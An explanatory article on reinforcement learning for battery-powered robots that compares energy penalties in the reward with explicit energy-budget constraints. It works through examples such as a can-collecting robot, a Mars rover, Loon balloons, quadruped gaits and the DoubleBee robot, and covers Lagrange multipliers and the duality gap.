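# Energy limits for autonomous robots: reward penalties versus constraints in the learning objective

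## What does it mean to put an energy limit in the reward or in the learning objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After each action, the machine receives a numerical score, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, pick things up and steer underwater. Many of these robots run on batteries, so engineers have to decide where to put the energy limit in the training problem.

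The designer has to include the energy limit somewhere in training, because otherwise the robot won't learn to save energy. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) describes how an underwater vehicle scored only on task accuracy learns forceful, oscillating thruster commands, which reach the target quickly but waste energy.

The designer's two main options are to subtract a penalty for energy use from the score, or to leave the score alone and accept only behaviour that stays within a stated amount of energy. These are sometimes nearly interchangeable, and defining a few terms will help show when they differ.

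### A robot that collects cans

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses the example of a battery-powered robot that drives around an office collecting empty soda cans. At each step, the robot observes its *state*, which in this simplified example is only whether the battery is high or low. It then takes an *action*, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Each can is worth 1. If the battery dies during a search, a person has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The *reward function* is the rule that produces these numbers.

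A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. "Always search" is a policy, and so is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A policy can also involve chance, such as searching with 70% probability and waiting otherwise. Training changes only the policy.

The battery level also changes randomly. A search that starts with a low battery sometimes leaves it low and sometimes drains it completely, with fixed probabilities. When the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*. The state must then contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If it omits the battery level, no policy can respond to that level.

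The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run. For a robot that works for years this sum can grow without end, so designers usually apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the eleventh step counts about a third as much as one collected on the first, and a robot that earned one point per step forever would have a return of exactly 10. Luck affects every run, so the learner maximises the *expected* return, which is the average over all possible runs.

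Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, waiting brings in one, and a search on low charge kills the battery one time in ten. Searching on low charge then earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points on average, against 1 for waiting and 0 for going home. If half of all searches on high charge bring the battery down to low, and γ is 0.9, the best policy is to always search and never recharge, leaving people to rescue the robot whenever its battery dies. The robot is working correctly, because the designer's penalty for a flat battery equals the reward for only three cans, and the extra cans from searching outweigh that penalty.

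### The reward function and the learning objective

The reward function scores one step, while the *learning objective* is the whole optimisation problem, meaning what the learner should maximise and under which constraints. The two are easy to confuse in an ordinary Markov decision process because the objective is just to maximise expected return, so everything the designer cares about has to be in the reward.

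Sutton and Barto's chapter offers the *reward hypothesis* as a justification for this approach. Under this hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Not everyone accepts the strong version. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (MDP is short for Markov decision process) observes that many real problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. It gives the example of a robot that must keep up its success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

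Both designs fit on a line each. Write rₜ for the task reward at step t, eₜ for the energy the robot uses in that step, and E for the average over runs. With a *penalty*, the learner's problem is:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − w·eₜ) ]

The *penalty weight* w is a fixed number that sets how much reward one unit of energy costs. With a *constraint*, the problem is:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ eₜ ] ≤ B

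B is the *budget*, in physical units such as watt-hours. The learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those that stay within the budget, so no amount of reward can make up for exceeding it. This second problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define as a standard Markov decision process with an added component that describes the limits.

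In practice, the two approaches differ in the number the designer has to supply. An engineer can calculate the limit B from the battery and the length of the mission. Nobody can calculate the weight w this way, because its unit is reward points per watt-hour and the designer made up the points. Wang and Liu complain in their underwater study that a designer who uses a weight learns how much power the robot draws only after training it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, had the same problem with walking humanoids, where testing a single weight can take hours to days of training.

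Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the complaint to all of deep learning and add a point about accountability. If a team lowers a penalty weight, the change looks like routine tuning, even though the robot will now use more energy. If the team instead raises a budget from 300 to 400 watt-hours, anyone reading the specification can see that the requirement has changed, and anyone with a meter can check whether the robot meets it. This seems right wherever the energy limit is a firm requirement.

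Often, though, a robot has no strict energy limit. A factory arm on mains power has an electricity bill but no battery to run down, so a reward penalty is the natural tool. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. Penalties are also much less work, because a penalised reward is still one number and any standard training program will accept it. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the constrained approach to a legged robot for the Moon, notes that each cost function needs its own critic, a network that estimates how much of that cost is still to come. That rules out the well-known off-the-shelf programs.

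A limit can also be enforced outside the learner. A planner can assign the robot only jobs that the battery will cover, or a separate program called a *shield* can block or replace any action that would break the limit. In that case, neither formula above needs an energy term.

### Power, charge, and what "within the limit" covers

Power is the rate at which a robot uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is an amount, and a convenient unit for batteries is the watt-hour. According to NASA JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Status Report*, 200 watt-hours will run a 100-watt bulb for two hours. A battery's *state of charge* is the share of its capacity still available.

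Average power alone cannot show whether NASA's Perseverance rover has enough energy for an hour of peak demand, because that also depends on how much charge its batteries hold at the start. According to NASA JPL's *Power*, the rover's nuclear generator supplied a steady 110 watts or so at the start of the mission, while demand during science work can reach 900 watts. Two batteries supply the difference. An hour at 900 watts therefore drains about 790 watt-hours from the batteries, and the generator needs more than seven hours to replace that energy, even with everything else switched off.

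The designer also has to choose what the limit applies to. Wachi and his co-authors count seven common ways to write one. Three of them matter most for energy:

| The limit applies to | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| the average over runs | E[ Σ eₜ ] ≤ B | some runs over budget, if others come in under |
| every run | P[ Σ eₜ ≤ B ] = 1 | bursts of heavy use within a run |
| every moment | P[ eₜ ≤ b ] = 1 for every t | any total, if no single step uses more than b |

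(P stands for probability.) The top row is the popular one because a cost that adds up over time has the same mathematical form as a return, so existing methods for returns also work for it. It is also the weakest of the three for a robot with a battery. If one run uses nothing and another uses 600 watt-hours, the average is 300, but a 400-watt-hour battery will run out before the end of the second run unless something recharges it on the way. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same objection about individual requests to an agent. It describes a variant, the budgeted Markov decision process, which takes account of the remaining allowance but still constrains only the expected cost.

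Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for limits on the worst moment of a run. A run with many small costs and one enormous one can have an acceptable total and still end in disaster. For a battery, such a limit means that the charge never falls below some floor. A charge floor is usually meant as a *hard limit*, which must hold at every moment of every run.

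The constraint that Huang and colleagues recommend for energy use over a period limits a discounted sum, so energy that the robot spends late in a run counts for less. With γ = 0.99, a watt-hour spent a hundred steps in counts as 0.37 of a watt-hour, although the battery still has to supply the full watt-hour. A robot can therefore satisfy a 300 watt-hour constraint of this kind while using more than 300 watt-hours.

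### Why training usually assumes resets

Learning by trial and error involves many failures, and the standard way to cope is to start again. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes training for many tasks as a series of *episodes*. After each episode, a *reset* returns the robot to a standard starting state, and the next episode begins as if nothing had happened. On real hardware, a script or a person has to put things back, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) pointed out. Resetting a simulator takes no effort, and most training happens in simulators. Wang and Liu's team trained each of its underwater policies on 100 million frames of simulated experience, with more failures than a physical vehicle could go through.

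Resets also keep a robot learning. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to move objects around a table and varied how often the scene went back to its starting layout. One of their models, OpenVLA, succeeded 65% of the time with a reset after every task, 37% with a reset after every four, and never with a reset after every thirty-two. With long gaps between resets, objects drifted out of the arm's reach. From then on, every attempt received zero reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

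Every attempt a physical robot makes uses time and other resources, even when it fails. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) left a small home-built arm to practise by itself for ten minutes. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds it spent executing a policy, and a person had to step in once.

A flat battery can leave a robot stuck, just as an object out of reach can. The can-collecting robot avoids this problem because its model includes a rescue, which returns the battery to high with a penalty of 3. That assumption fails on Mars, where nobody can rescue the robot. Many learning algorithms make an even stronger assumption, that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other.

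### The rover example

In a simple example, a solar-powered rover gains 300 watt-hours a day and picks one of three plans each morning.

| Plan | Science points | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 Wh |
| Short drive | 4 | 300 Wh |
| Long drive | 10 | 600 Wh |

The example's figure of 300 is realistic for a bad season. NASA JPL's *Mars Rover Opportunity Busy Through Depth of Winter* (2016) reports that the solar-powered rover Opportunity was generating more than 460 watt-hours a day that January. In an earlier winter, its output had dipped below 300 watt-hours a day for more than two months, and its team did no driving or rock-grinding for more than four months. A real rover has to run its radio and computer from the same supply, so the 300 is best read as what remains for driving after powering them.

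In the constrained design, the points stay the same and the rover may use at most 300 watt-hours a day on average. In the penalty design, there is no limit, but each watt-hour subtracts w points, so the three plans are worth 0, 4 − 300w and 10 − 600w. Which plans should the rover choose, and how often, to earn the most science within the limit? Would any value of w lead a rover with no limit to choose the same plans just as often?

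## How is energy use written into a reward, and what behaviour results?

To apply the rover's penalty of w points per watt-hour, the designer needs to know how many watt-hours each plan uses. This can be hard to work out for a robot with a dozen motors, especially in a simulator. Designers therefore often penalise something easier to compute, such as the force in the joints, and hope that energy use falls too. The choice of what to penalise affects what the robot learns, even when the task reward stays the same.

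### Six ways to write the energy term

| What the term scores | Formula for one step | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| squared torque or action size | −w Σ τᵢ² or −w Σ aᵢ² | gentle, smooth commands |
| electrical energy | −w·P·Δt | fewer joules, whichever motor uses them |
| energy per distance | −w·E/d | travelling at the most economical speed |
| energy, with a bounded exponential | w·(exp(−E/E₀) − 1) | saving energy, with a cap on what one step can cost |
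| excess over a limit | −w·max(0, P − Pₘₐₓ) | staying under the limit, but not saving below it |
| remaining charge | +w·b | keeping the battery full |

(τᵢ is the torque, or turning force, of motor i and aᵢ is the command sent to it. P is the power drawn, Δt the length of a step, E the energy used in the step, d the distance covered, E₀ a scale that the designer picks, and b the charge in the battery.)

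Squared torque is a reasonable stand-in for energy because an electric motor's current rises with its torque, and the heat lost in its windings rises with the square of the current. Squaring also penalizes one hard push more than several gentle ones.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, tested terms for control effort on standard simulated tasks. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. With no effort term, the learned policy kept switching between large forces in opposite directions, even after the pole was up. Adding the bonus for small commands that the benchmark normally includes in its reward cut average effort in the second half of a run from 1.46 to 0.07, with almost no loss of task reward. For a walking humanoid, however, effort was slightly higher with the bonus than without it. The team suspects that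 this happened because of how the benchmark combines the bonus with the task reward.

A penalty on action size also weights every motor equally. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, rejected it for DoubleBee, a robot with two wheels and two tilting propellers, because equal commands to a wheel and a propeller use very different amounts of electricity. Such a penalty could even favour high energy use because of how DoubleBee's commands are scaled. A propeller command of −1 means off, and a command of 0 sets a target of 320 radians per second, which is already above the roughly 236 that the simulated propellers can reach. A penalty on squared commands would therefore be zero for a command of 0, which gives full thrust, and highest for the command that switches the propellers off.

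Penalising electrical energy avoids this problem, but the designer needs a meter or a model of each motor. A common shortcut is to penalise mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. Mechanical power is zero when a joint holds a load still, even though the motor draws current, so a robot penalised only for mechanical power can hold an energy-intensive pose without penalty.

A robot that is penalised for exceeding a limit will still exceed it whenever the extra task reward is larger than the penalty, so the limit is not a true constraint. The shape of the penalty also affects behaviour. FleetRL, a software package for training systems that charge electric vehicles, penalises violations of a state-of-charge limit with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, so making a large violation larger adds almost nothing to the penalty.

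### Why a bonus for remaining charge leads to hoarding

Suppose the rover's designer wants it to keep a reserve, and adds a daily bonus of 0.01 points for each watt-hour left in the battery. The long drive earns 10 points for 600 watt-hours, or about 0.017 points per watt-hour, which is more than one day's bonus. But the rover can use a watt-hour only once, and it collects the bonus every day that it doesn't. Keeping 100 watt-hours for ten days earns 10 points, while driving with them earns at most 1.7. The rover therefore does better to hoard its charge, at least until the battery is too full to store more solar energy.

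The designer can fix this by rewarding the change in charge, w·(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ). The robot then earns the bonus once for each watt-hour it gains and loses it once for each watt-hour it uses. This is the ordinary energy penalty plus a reward for charging.

*Potential-based shaping* is a similar-looking method with a different purpose. It gives the robot extra hints during training without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ that scores each state, such as 0.01 points per watt-hour of charge, and adds this to the reward at every step:

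F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a run, the F terms almost entirely cancel, because the amount added for reaching a state on one step is subtracted on the next. In an endless run, their discounted sum is −Φ(first state). If runs end, the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, which gives the same result. This sum is the same for every policy, so the policies keep their ranking.

With γ = 0.9, for example, a rover that stores an extra 100 watt-hours receives 0.9 points immediately, then loses 0.1 points on each later day that it keeps that energy. After discounting, those losses add up to 0.9, so the rover gains nothing by storing the extra energy.

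Shaping can speed up learning because the robot gets feedback about its charge straight away, perhaps long before its battery runs flat. But it cannot enforce a limit, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The can-collecting robot's best policy was to keep searching on a low battery and let people rescue it, and this would still be its best policy with any amount of shaping.

### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

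Horses walk, trot and gallop at different speeds, and biologists have explained the changes by energy use, since each gait is the cheapest over some range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a robot would find similar gaits if its reward included an energy cost. The team trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg, with roughly this reward at each step:

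r = 20v* − 20·|v − v*| − 0.04·(mechanical power)

Here v is the robot's forward speed and v* is the target speed. The full reward also has small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, but no terms for gait or foot movement.

At a target of 0.375 metres per second, the robot learned to walk. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs moving together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. A physical A1 robot showed the same gaits without further training. Without the energy term, the simulated robots tapped their feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors.

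The energy term alone was not enough. On flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only when the simulated ground was slightly uneven. A single policy trained on the whole range of speeds learned only to walk and trot. To get all three gaits from one policy, the team first had to train a separate policy for each gait and use those policies as teachers.

The savings also varied with speed. Per metre travelled, the learned policies used 30.7 units of energy when walking, 41.2 when trotting and 90.7 when bouncing. A conventional controller given the same gaits used 87.0, 77.2 and 93.9. The learned bounce therefore used only slightly less energy than the conventional one, even though the conventional controller is a fairly weak baseline because it does not directly minimise energy use.

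On these figures, a reward for low energy per metre would favour walking slowly, but only because the figures leave out the electronics. If the units are joules, a computer that draws 20 watts throughout would add about 57 joules per metre to the walk, 21 to the trot and 14 to the bounce. The trot would then use the least energy, at about 62 joules per metre. With energy per metre, the robot no longer scores well by standing still, since it uses some energy and covers no distance. But the ratio becomes enormous at very low speeds, so in practice it needs a cap.

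### Standing still and falling over

The easiest way for a robot to save energy is to stand still. Fu and colleagues report that their robot learned to do this first, about 500 rounds into a 15,000-round training run, and only later started to move. With a heavier weight on the energy penalty, a robot may never start to move.

Bohez and colleagues saw this with a simulated Minitaur, another four-legged robot. Its reward was its forward speed minus a weight times the power its motors drew, with an extra penalty when its legs hit its body. The robot stood still at a weight of 0.003. At 0.001, it ran at its full speed of about 1.25 metres per second, with an average penalty of 775 watts before weighting. Smaller weights roughly doubled the penalty and left the speed unchanged.

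The behaviour flips because raising the penalty weight lowers the score for running much more than the score for standing still, which has a penalty of about 55 watts. With a weight of 0.001, running scores 1.25 − 0.78 = 0.47 per step and standing scores −0.05. With a weight of 0.003, running scores about −1.1 and standing −0.16. The two are equal at a weight of around 0.0017, but the robot will learn to walk slowly only if a slower gait scores better than both. The team found a moderate speed difficult to obtain. Even when they stopped rewarding speed above a target, the robot stood still at the heaviest weight and usually ran too fast at the lighter ones.

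Penalties can also make it better for a robot to end an episode early. The simulator that Fu and colleagues used stops an episode if the robot's body drops below 28 centimetres or tilts too far, and no further reward or penalty follows. Without the first term of the reward, 20v*, every step would score zero or less. The trotting robot would lose 1.4 points a step for running slightly faster than its target and about 1.6 more for its energy use (again taking the units as joules). Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, it would lose about 3,000 points before discounting. A robot that stood still and then collapsed after 30 steps would lose only about 540, so collapsing would be the better policy.

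The 20v* term, a bonus for each step that the robot stays up, removes this incentive. It exactly cancels the speed penalty that a robot gets for standing still, so a stationary robot scores about zero, a trotting one about 15, and a fallen one nothing. A designer who adds an energy penalty to a working reward has to check that this ordering still holds, because a large enough penalty makes the reward for every step negative again.

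### The Loon balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, flew balloons that provided internet access from the stratosphere. Each balloon had to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground, but it had no engine for moving sideways and could only change its altitude to find a wind blowing the right way. Loon and Google AI trained a controller for this task in simulation.

Most of the reward depended on distance. Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*, give this part as 1 point per step inside the 50 km circle and

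0.4 × 2^(−(x − 50)/τ)

outside it, where x is the distance in kilometres and τ is the distance over which the reward halves. A balloon that drifts across the line therefore drops from 1 point to 0.4 at once. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes the other ingredient as a power regularisation term, meaning an added term that discourages power use.

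The energy these balloons use and collect depends on whether they are climbing or descending and on the time of day. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator of this kind of balloon, a pump uses battery power to force air into the envelope and make the balloon heavier. Letting air out to climb takes almost no power. Solar panels recharge the battery by day, while at night the communications equipment keeps draining it. A good policy therefore has to plan for the night. Google Research's *The Balloon Learning Environment* describes learned agents that do this by descending in the afternoon to store potential energy. They run the pump while the sun is powering it and can then climb after dark using little power.

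To learn a plan like that, the policy must observe the battery's charge. Loon's patent application, *Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, Gendron-Bellemare and colleagues, 2021), lists stored power and the sun's elevation among the possible inputs. It also describes running 30 to 60 training systems in parallel with different settings, including how steeply the reward falls off, and discarding the ones that do badly. Few robotics teams have the resources to tune a reward this way.

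In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned controller flew balloons for nearly 3,000 hours. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that it kept them within range of the target more often than Loon's older, hand-designed controller did, and used less power. The older controller headed straight for the target, often overshot and had to turn back, while the learned controller stayed within range as passively as it could.

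The test doesn't show how much of the saving came from the power term. The distance reward also helps, because it is flat inside the circle. A balloon 40 km from the centre gets the same reward as one directly overhead, so moving closer would use energy without increasing the reward. However, the flat region also has a drawback. *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (2024) reports that balloon agents learned to exploit the geometry of the target region, and then did worse in conditions they hadn't trained on. A reward that rises towards the centre kept them in the region for longer on average, though it would also make a Loon balloon's pump run more.

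Other balloon teams handled energy differently to suit their hardware. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues (2025) kept the distance formula but left power out, because their balloons are not short of it. Saunders and his team used cheap latex balloons that climb by dropping sand and descend by venting helium, neither of which they can replace in flight. They also used the distance formula, but designed the actions to save sand and helium. Their policy chooses a target altitude and how slowly to get there, and a slower change uses less of them.

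According to Candido, even Loon used a separate safety layer around the learned policy in addition to the reward. The public simulator has a similar layer to guard against running out of power, but the documentation warns that the battery can still run out in extreme conditions.

### A robot with wheels and propellers

Li and colleagues trained a robot called DoubleBee to climb steps. In simulation, it never climbed a 6 cm step with its propellers off, because the step is as high as the wheels' radius. Flying over the step would waste energy, since even hovering takes about 2.5 times the power the trained policy uses while climbing. The robot needs some thrust at the edge of the step and much less elsewhere.

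The team first built a power model. It measured the propellers on a test bench and fitted a curve that gives their power from the command sent to them, with a typical error of 1.65 watts. A second curve gives the power of the wheels from their commanded speed. Adding the two and multiplying by the 0.02 seconds between commands gives E, the energy for one step in joules. The penalty has the bounded exponential form:

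4 × (exp(−E/20) − 1)

On 6 cm steps, the trained policy drew 286 watts on average, or 5.7 joules per time step, which incurs a penalty of about 1 point. Hovering incurs about 2 points, and the penalty is capped at 4 points per time step. The cap keeps a few extreme time steps from outweighing the rest of the reward, but it also penalises bursts less than steady use of the same energy. Using 20 joules in one time step incurs 2.5 points, while spreading them over four incurs 3.5. However, the propellers produce thrust more efficiently when power is spread out, because 30% more power gives only about 19% more thrust.

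The energy penalty is one of many terms, and these are the main ones:

| Part of the reward | Weight or points |
|---|---|
| progress to the goal, height gained, forward progress, settled climb | 2 each |
| useful thrust (four terms) | 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2 |
| electrical energy | 4 |
| tilting by more than 3.6° | 4.5 |
| stalling near the target | 6 |
| reaching the goal | 1,000 points, plus 9 for each step left |
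| propeller collision | −30 points |

The reward encourages thrust and penalises the power that thrust requires. The team included the thrust terms because it did not expect a robot rewarded only for saving energy to discover how to climb. For the same reason, the team first trained the policy without the energy penalty and added the penalty once the robot could climb.

The team repeated the second stage with different penalty weights. With no penalty, the robot cleared a 6 cm step in 52.6% of episodes and used an average of 740 joules in those where it climbed exactly one step. With a weight of 4, the figures were 39.8% and 658 joules. With a weight of 8, they were 11.8% and 505 joules. The team chose 4, which reduced energy per climb by 11% and successes by about a quarter compared with no penalty. That is a poor trade-off if the robot has to retry after each failure, since failed attempts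 also use energy. The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

The fully learned policy still compares well with simpler ways of controlling the propellers. The best policy with constant thrust drew 391 watts and cleared the step in 22.5% of episodes. Two others switched between low and high thrust when they detected a step. One drew only 264 watts, less than the fully learned policy, but both used more energy per climb than it did, at 707 and 794 joules. Penalising average power in the reward can therefore favour a different policy than penalising energy per completed job.

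The bonus for reaching the goal corrects the robot's incentive to prolong an episode, which is the reverse of the incentive to fall over to escape penalties. DoubleBee earns about 9 points per step just for staying upright with its propellers working. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, and reaching the goal ends it. If the bonus were a flat 1,000 points, a robot that finished at step 150 would give up to 450 more steps, worth about 4,050 points. It would do better to linger near the goal and finish at the last moment, if at all.

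The team therefore added 9 points for each step left, so finishing at step 150 earns 5,050. Waiting until step 250 earns 900 points along the way and 4,150 at the end, for the same total. Discounting then makes the earlier finish slightly better, and a robot that waits might also fall. The correction is only approximate, because the team observed 9 as an average in robots making no progress.

To get the bonus, the robot must also be close to the goal, at the right height, upright and nearly still. When the team rescored the same runs by horizontal distance alone, the number of successes rose by up to 6.3 times, but in many of the extra successes the robot had fallen over or was still toppling.

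On the physical robot, the policy climbed two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 trials. The robot drew 275 watts on average during those climbs, close to the simulated figure, although the hardware measurement includes everything the battery powers and the simulated one includes only the propellers and wheels.

The power model calculates wheel power from the commanded speed, so it misses the extra current that a wheel draws when it is stuck against a step. In training, pushing against a step with stalled wheels incurs no larger penalty than rolling freely at the same commanded speed. A policy could therefore lower its penalty by using less thrust and relying more on the wheels, even if this drained the battery faster. The team doesn't report that its policy learned to do this, but in the hardware tests the robot sometimes got stuck against a step and never backed away to try again. The run that used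 the most energy was one in which the chassis jammed. It used 1,788 joules, more than twice the average for a successful two-step climb.

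## When do a penalty and a constraint give the same behaviour?

The example rover gains 300 watt-hours a day. It can rest for no points, make a short drive that earns 4 points and uses 300 watt-hours, or make a long drive that earns 10 points and uses 600 watt-hours. Suppose first that it has no energy limit but loses w points for every 100 watt-hours it uses. The three plans are then worth 0, 4 − 3w and 10 − 6w points.

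The long drive is the best plan when w is below 10/6, or about 1.67, and resting is best above that. The short drive is never the best plan, because it beats resting only if w is below 1.33 and beats the long drive only if w is above 2. If a designer slowly raises w, the rover's energy use will therefore drop from 600 watt-hours a day straight to zero.

An average budget of 300 watt-hours a day leads to different behaviour. The long drive earns more points per watt-hour than the short one, so the rover does best by making the long drive on half of all days and resting on the others. This plan uses exactly 300 watt-hours and earns 5 points a day on average, compared with 4 points for making the short drive every day. If the limit applies to each day separately, the rover can never make the long drive, so the short drive is its best option.

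The designer can also penalise only the energy used above 300 watt-hours a day. The short drive then has no penalty, and the long drive is penalised for the 300 watt-hours it uses over the limit. Once the weight passes 2 points per 100 watt-hours, the long drive is worth less than 4 points, so the rover makes the short drive. Raising the weight to 20 or 200 does not change that choice.

| Design | What the rover does | Points per day | Energy per day |
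|---|---|---|---|
| penalty on all energy, w below 1.67 | long drive every day | 10 | 600 Wh |
| penalty on all energy, w above 1.67 | rests every day | 0 | 0 |
| at most 300 Wh a day on average | long drive half the time, rest half the time | 5 | 300 Wh |
| at most 300 Wh on every day | short drive every day | 4 | 300 Wh |
| penalty above 2 points per 100 Wh of excess | short drive every day | 4 | 300 Wh |

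An ordinary energy penalty therefore reproduces neither constraint, while a penalty on the excess reproduces the daily limit exactly.

### When the right weight exists

The short drive is never the best choice under the ordinary penalty because it uses half the energy of the long drive but earns less than half the points. If it earned 6 points instead of 4, it would be the best choice at any weight between 1.33 and 2. It would also be the best choice under an average budget of 300 watt-hours, because mixing long drives with rest earns only 5 points.

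Even then, the two designs give the same behaviour only because the budget equals the energy used by one of the plans. With a budget of 400 watt-hours, the best policy would be two short drives for every long one, and no penalty weight makes that mix better than every other policy.

A penalty matches a constraint much better when the robot can adjust its energy use smoothly and each extra watt-hour earns less than the one before. Suppose the rover can drive any distance and earns 6e − e²/2 points for using e hundred watt-hours. A penalty with weight w changes its score to 6e − e²/2 − we, which is highest at e = 6 − w. A weight of 3 makes the rover use 300 watt-hours, and a weight of 2 makes it use 400. For every budget between 0 and 600 watt-hours, there is one weight that makes the rover use exactly that amount.

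This is an example of a *convex* problem, in which a compromise between two solutions is always at least as good as the average of the two. Ramirez and colleagues give the general result that, in a convex problem, the solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one if each penalty weight equals the corresponding constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*. The multiplier is the extra reward per unit of added budget when the budget increases slightly. For the smooth rover at 300 watt-hours, it is 3 points per 100 watt-hours. To calculate it, the designer has to know the trade-off between points and energy near the budget, and with that knowledge there would be little need for training.

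In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same behaviour as the constraint. The same paper shows this with a problem that has one unknown, an angle x between 0° and 90°. The learner must minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a robot with an energy limit, cos x would represent how badly it does its task and sin x how much energy it uses.

With an energy limit of 0.5, the best angle is 30°, where energy use is exactly 0.5 and the task error is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x, where cos x is the task error, sin x is the energy use and c is the penalty weight. If c is below 1, the best angle is 90°, which uses twice the permitted energy. If c is above 1, the best angle is 0°, which uses no energy and has the largest possible error. At c = 1, these two angles tie. Setting c to the constrained problem's Lagrange multiplier,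 about 0.58, therefore gives 90° rather than 30°.

The rover jumps between extremes in the same way, but it could avoid this by mixing them. Mixing would also work for the angle if the limit applied to the average. Choosing between 0° and 90° by coin toss uses 0.5 on average and gives an average error of 0.5, far better than 0.87. This is of little use to a team that trains and ships a single image classifier, but a robot can mix because it chooses again at every step.

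### Why the right weight can still give the wrong policy

Because a robot can mix policies, constrained reinforcement learning has a duality gap of zero, unlike most non-convex problems. To define this gap, suppose the rover loses w points for each 100 watt-hours it uses but gains w points for each 100 watt-hours in its budget. This adjustment never lowers the score of a policy that stays within the budget, so the best adjusted score is at least as high as the best score under the constraint, whatever w is. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest value that this best adjusted score takes as w varies and the best score under the constraint.

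With a 300 watt-hour budget, the refund is 3w, so resting is worth 3w, the short drive 4 and the long drive 10 − 3w. The largest of these three values is lowest at w = 1.67, where it equals 5. The best mix of plans under the constraint also earns 5, so the gap is zero. If the rover had to stick to one plan, it could earn at most 4 within the budget, and the gap would be 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes in general. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin (*Slater's condition*). The rover meets Slater's condition because it can rest.

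The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. Reward and energy use are both weighted sums of these shares, so the third policy's reward and energy use are also the averages of the other two. The curve of best reward against energy budget is therefore concave, and a standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero.

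The result nearly holds when the policy is a neural network. If the network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, its time shares differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

Paternain's team concluded that penalty weights and energy budgets give the same *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs where the robot cannot gain reward without using more energy. If the designer could find the right weight, one ordinary training run would therefore seem to be enough.

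The theorem is about scores, but the designer wants a policy. At w = 1.67, the rover's penalised score is zero whether it drives far every day, rests every day, or mixes the two in any proportion. The half-and-half mix is one of the best policies, but so is a policy that uses twice the budget, and the reward doesn't favour the mix. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy with no randomness, so a training program that works perfectly may return a policy of driving far every day or one of resting every day.

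In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy and illustrates it with a robot that can be in two positions, left and right. On the left, the robot can stay and earn 0 points or move right and earn 1. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 point. A second score works like a battery: moving uses one unit and staying on the right gains one. The second score must average at least zero, and only the first step counts.

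Suppose two thirds of runs start on the left. The robot gains a unit in the third of runs that start on the right, so the constraint allows it to move in another third, which is half of the runs that start on the left. The best policy on the left is therefore to toss a fair coin to decide whether to move. This earns 2/3 of a point on average, while always staying earns 1/3 and always moving breaks the constraint. With a weight λ on the second score, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The robot always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, moving and staying are worth the same, so a fair coin scores no better than any other policy on the left.

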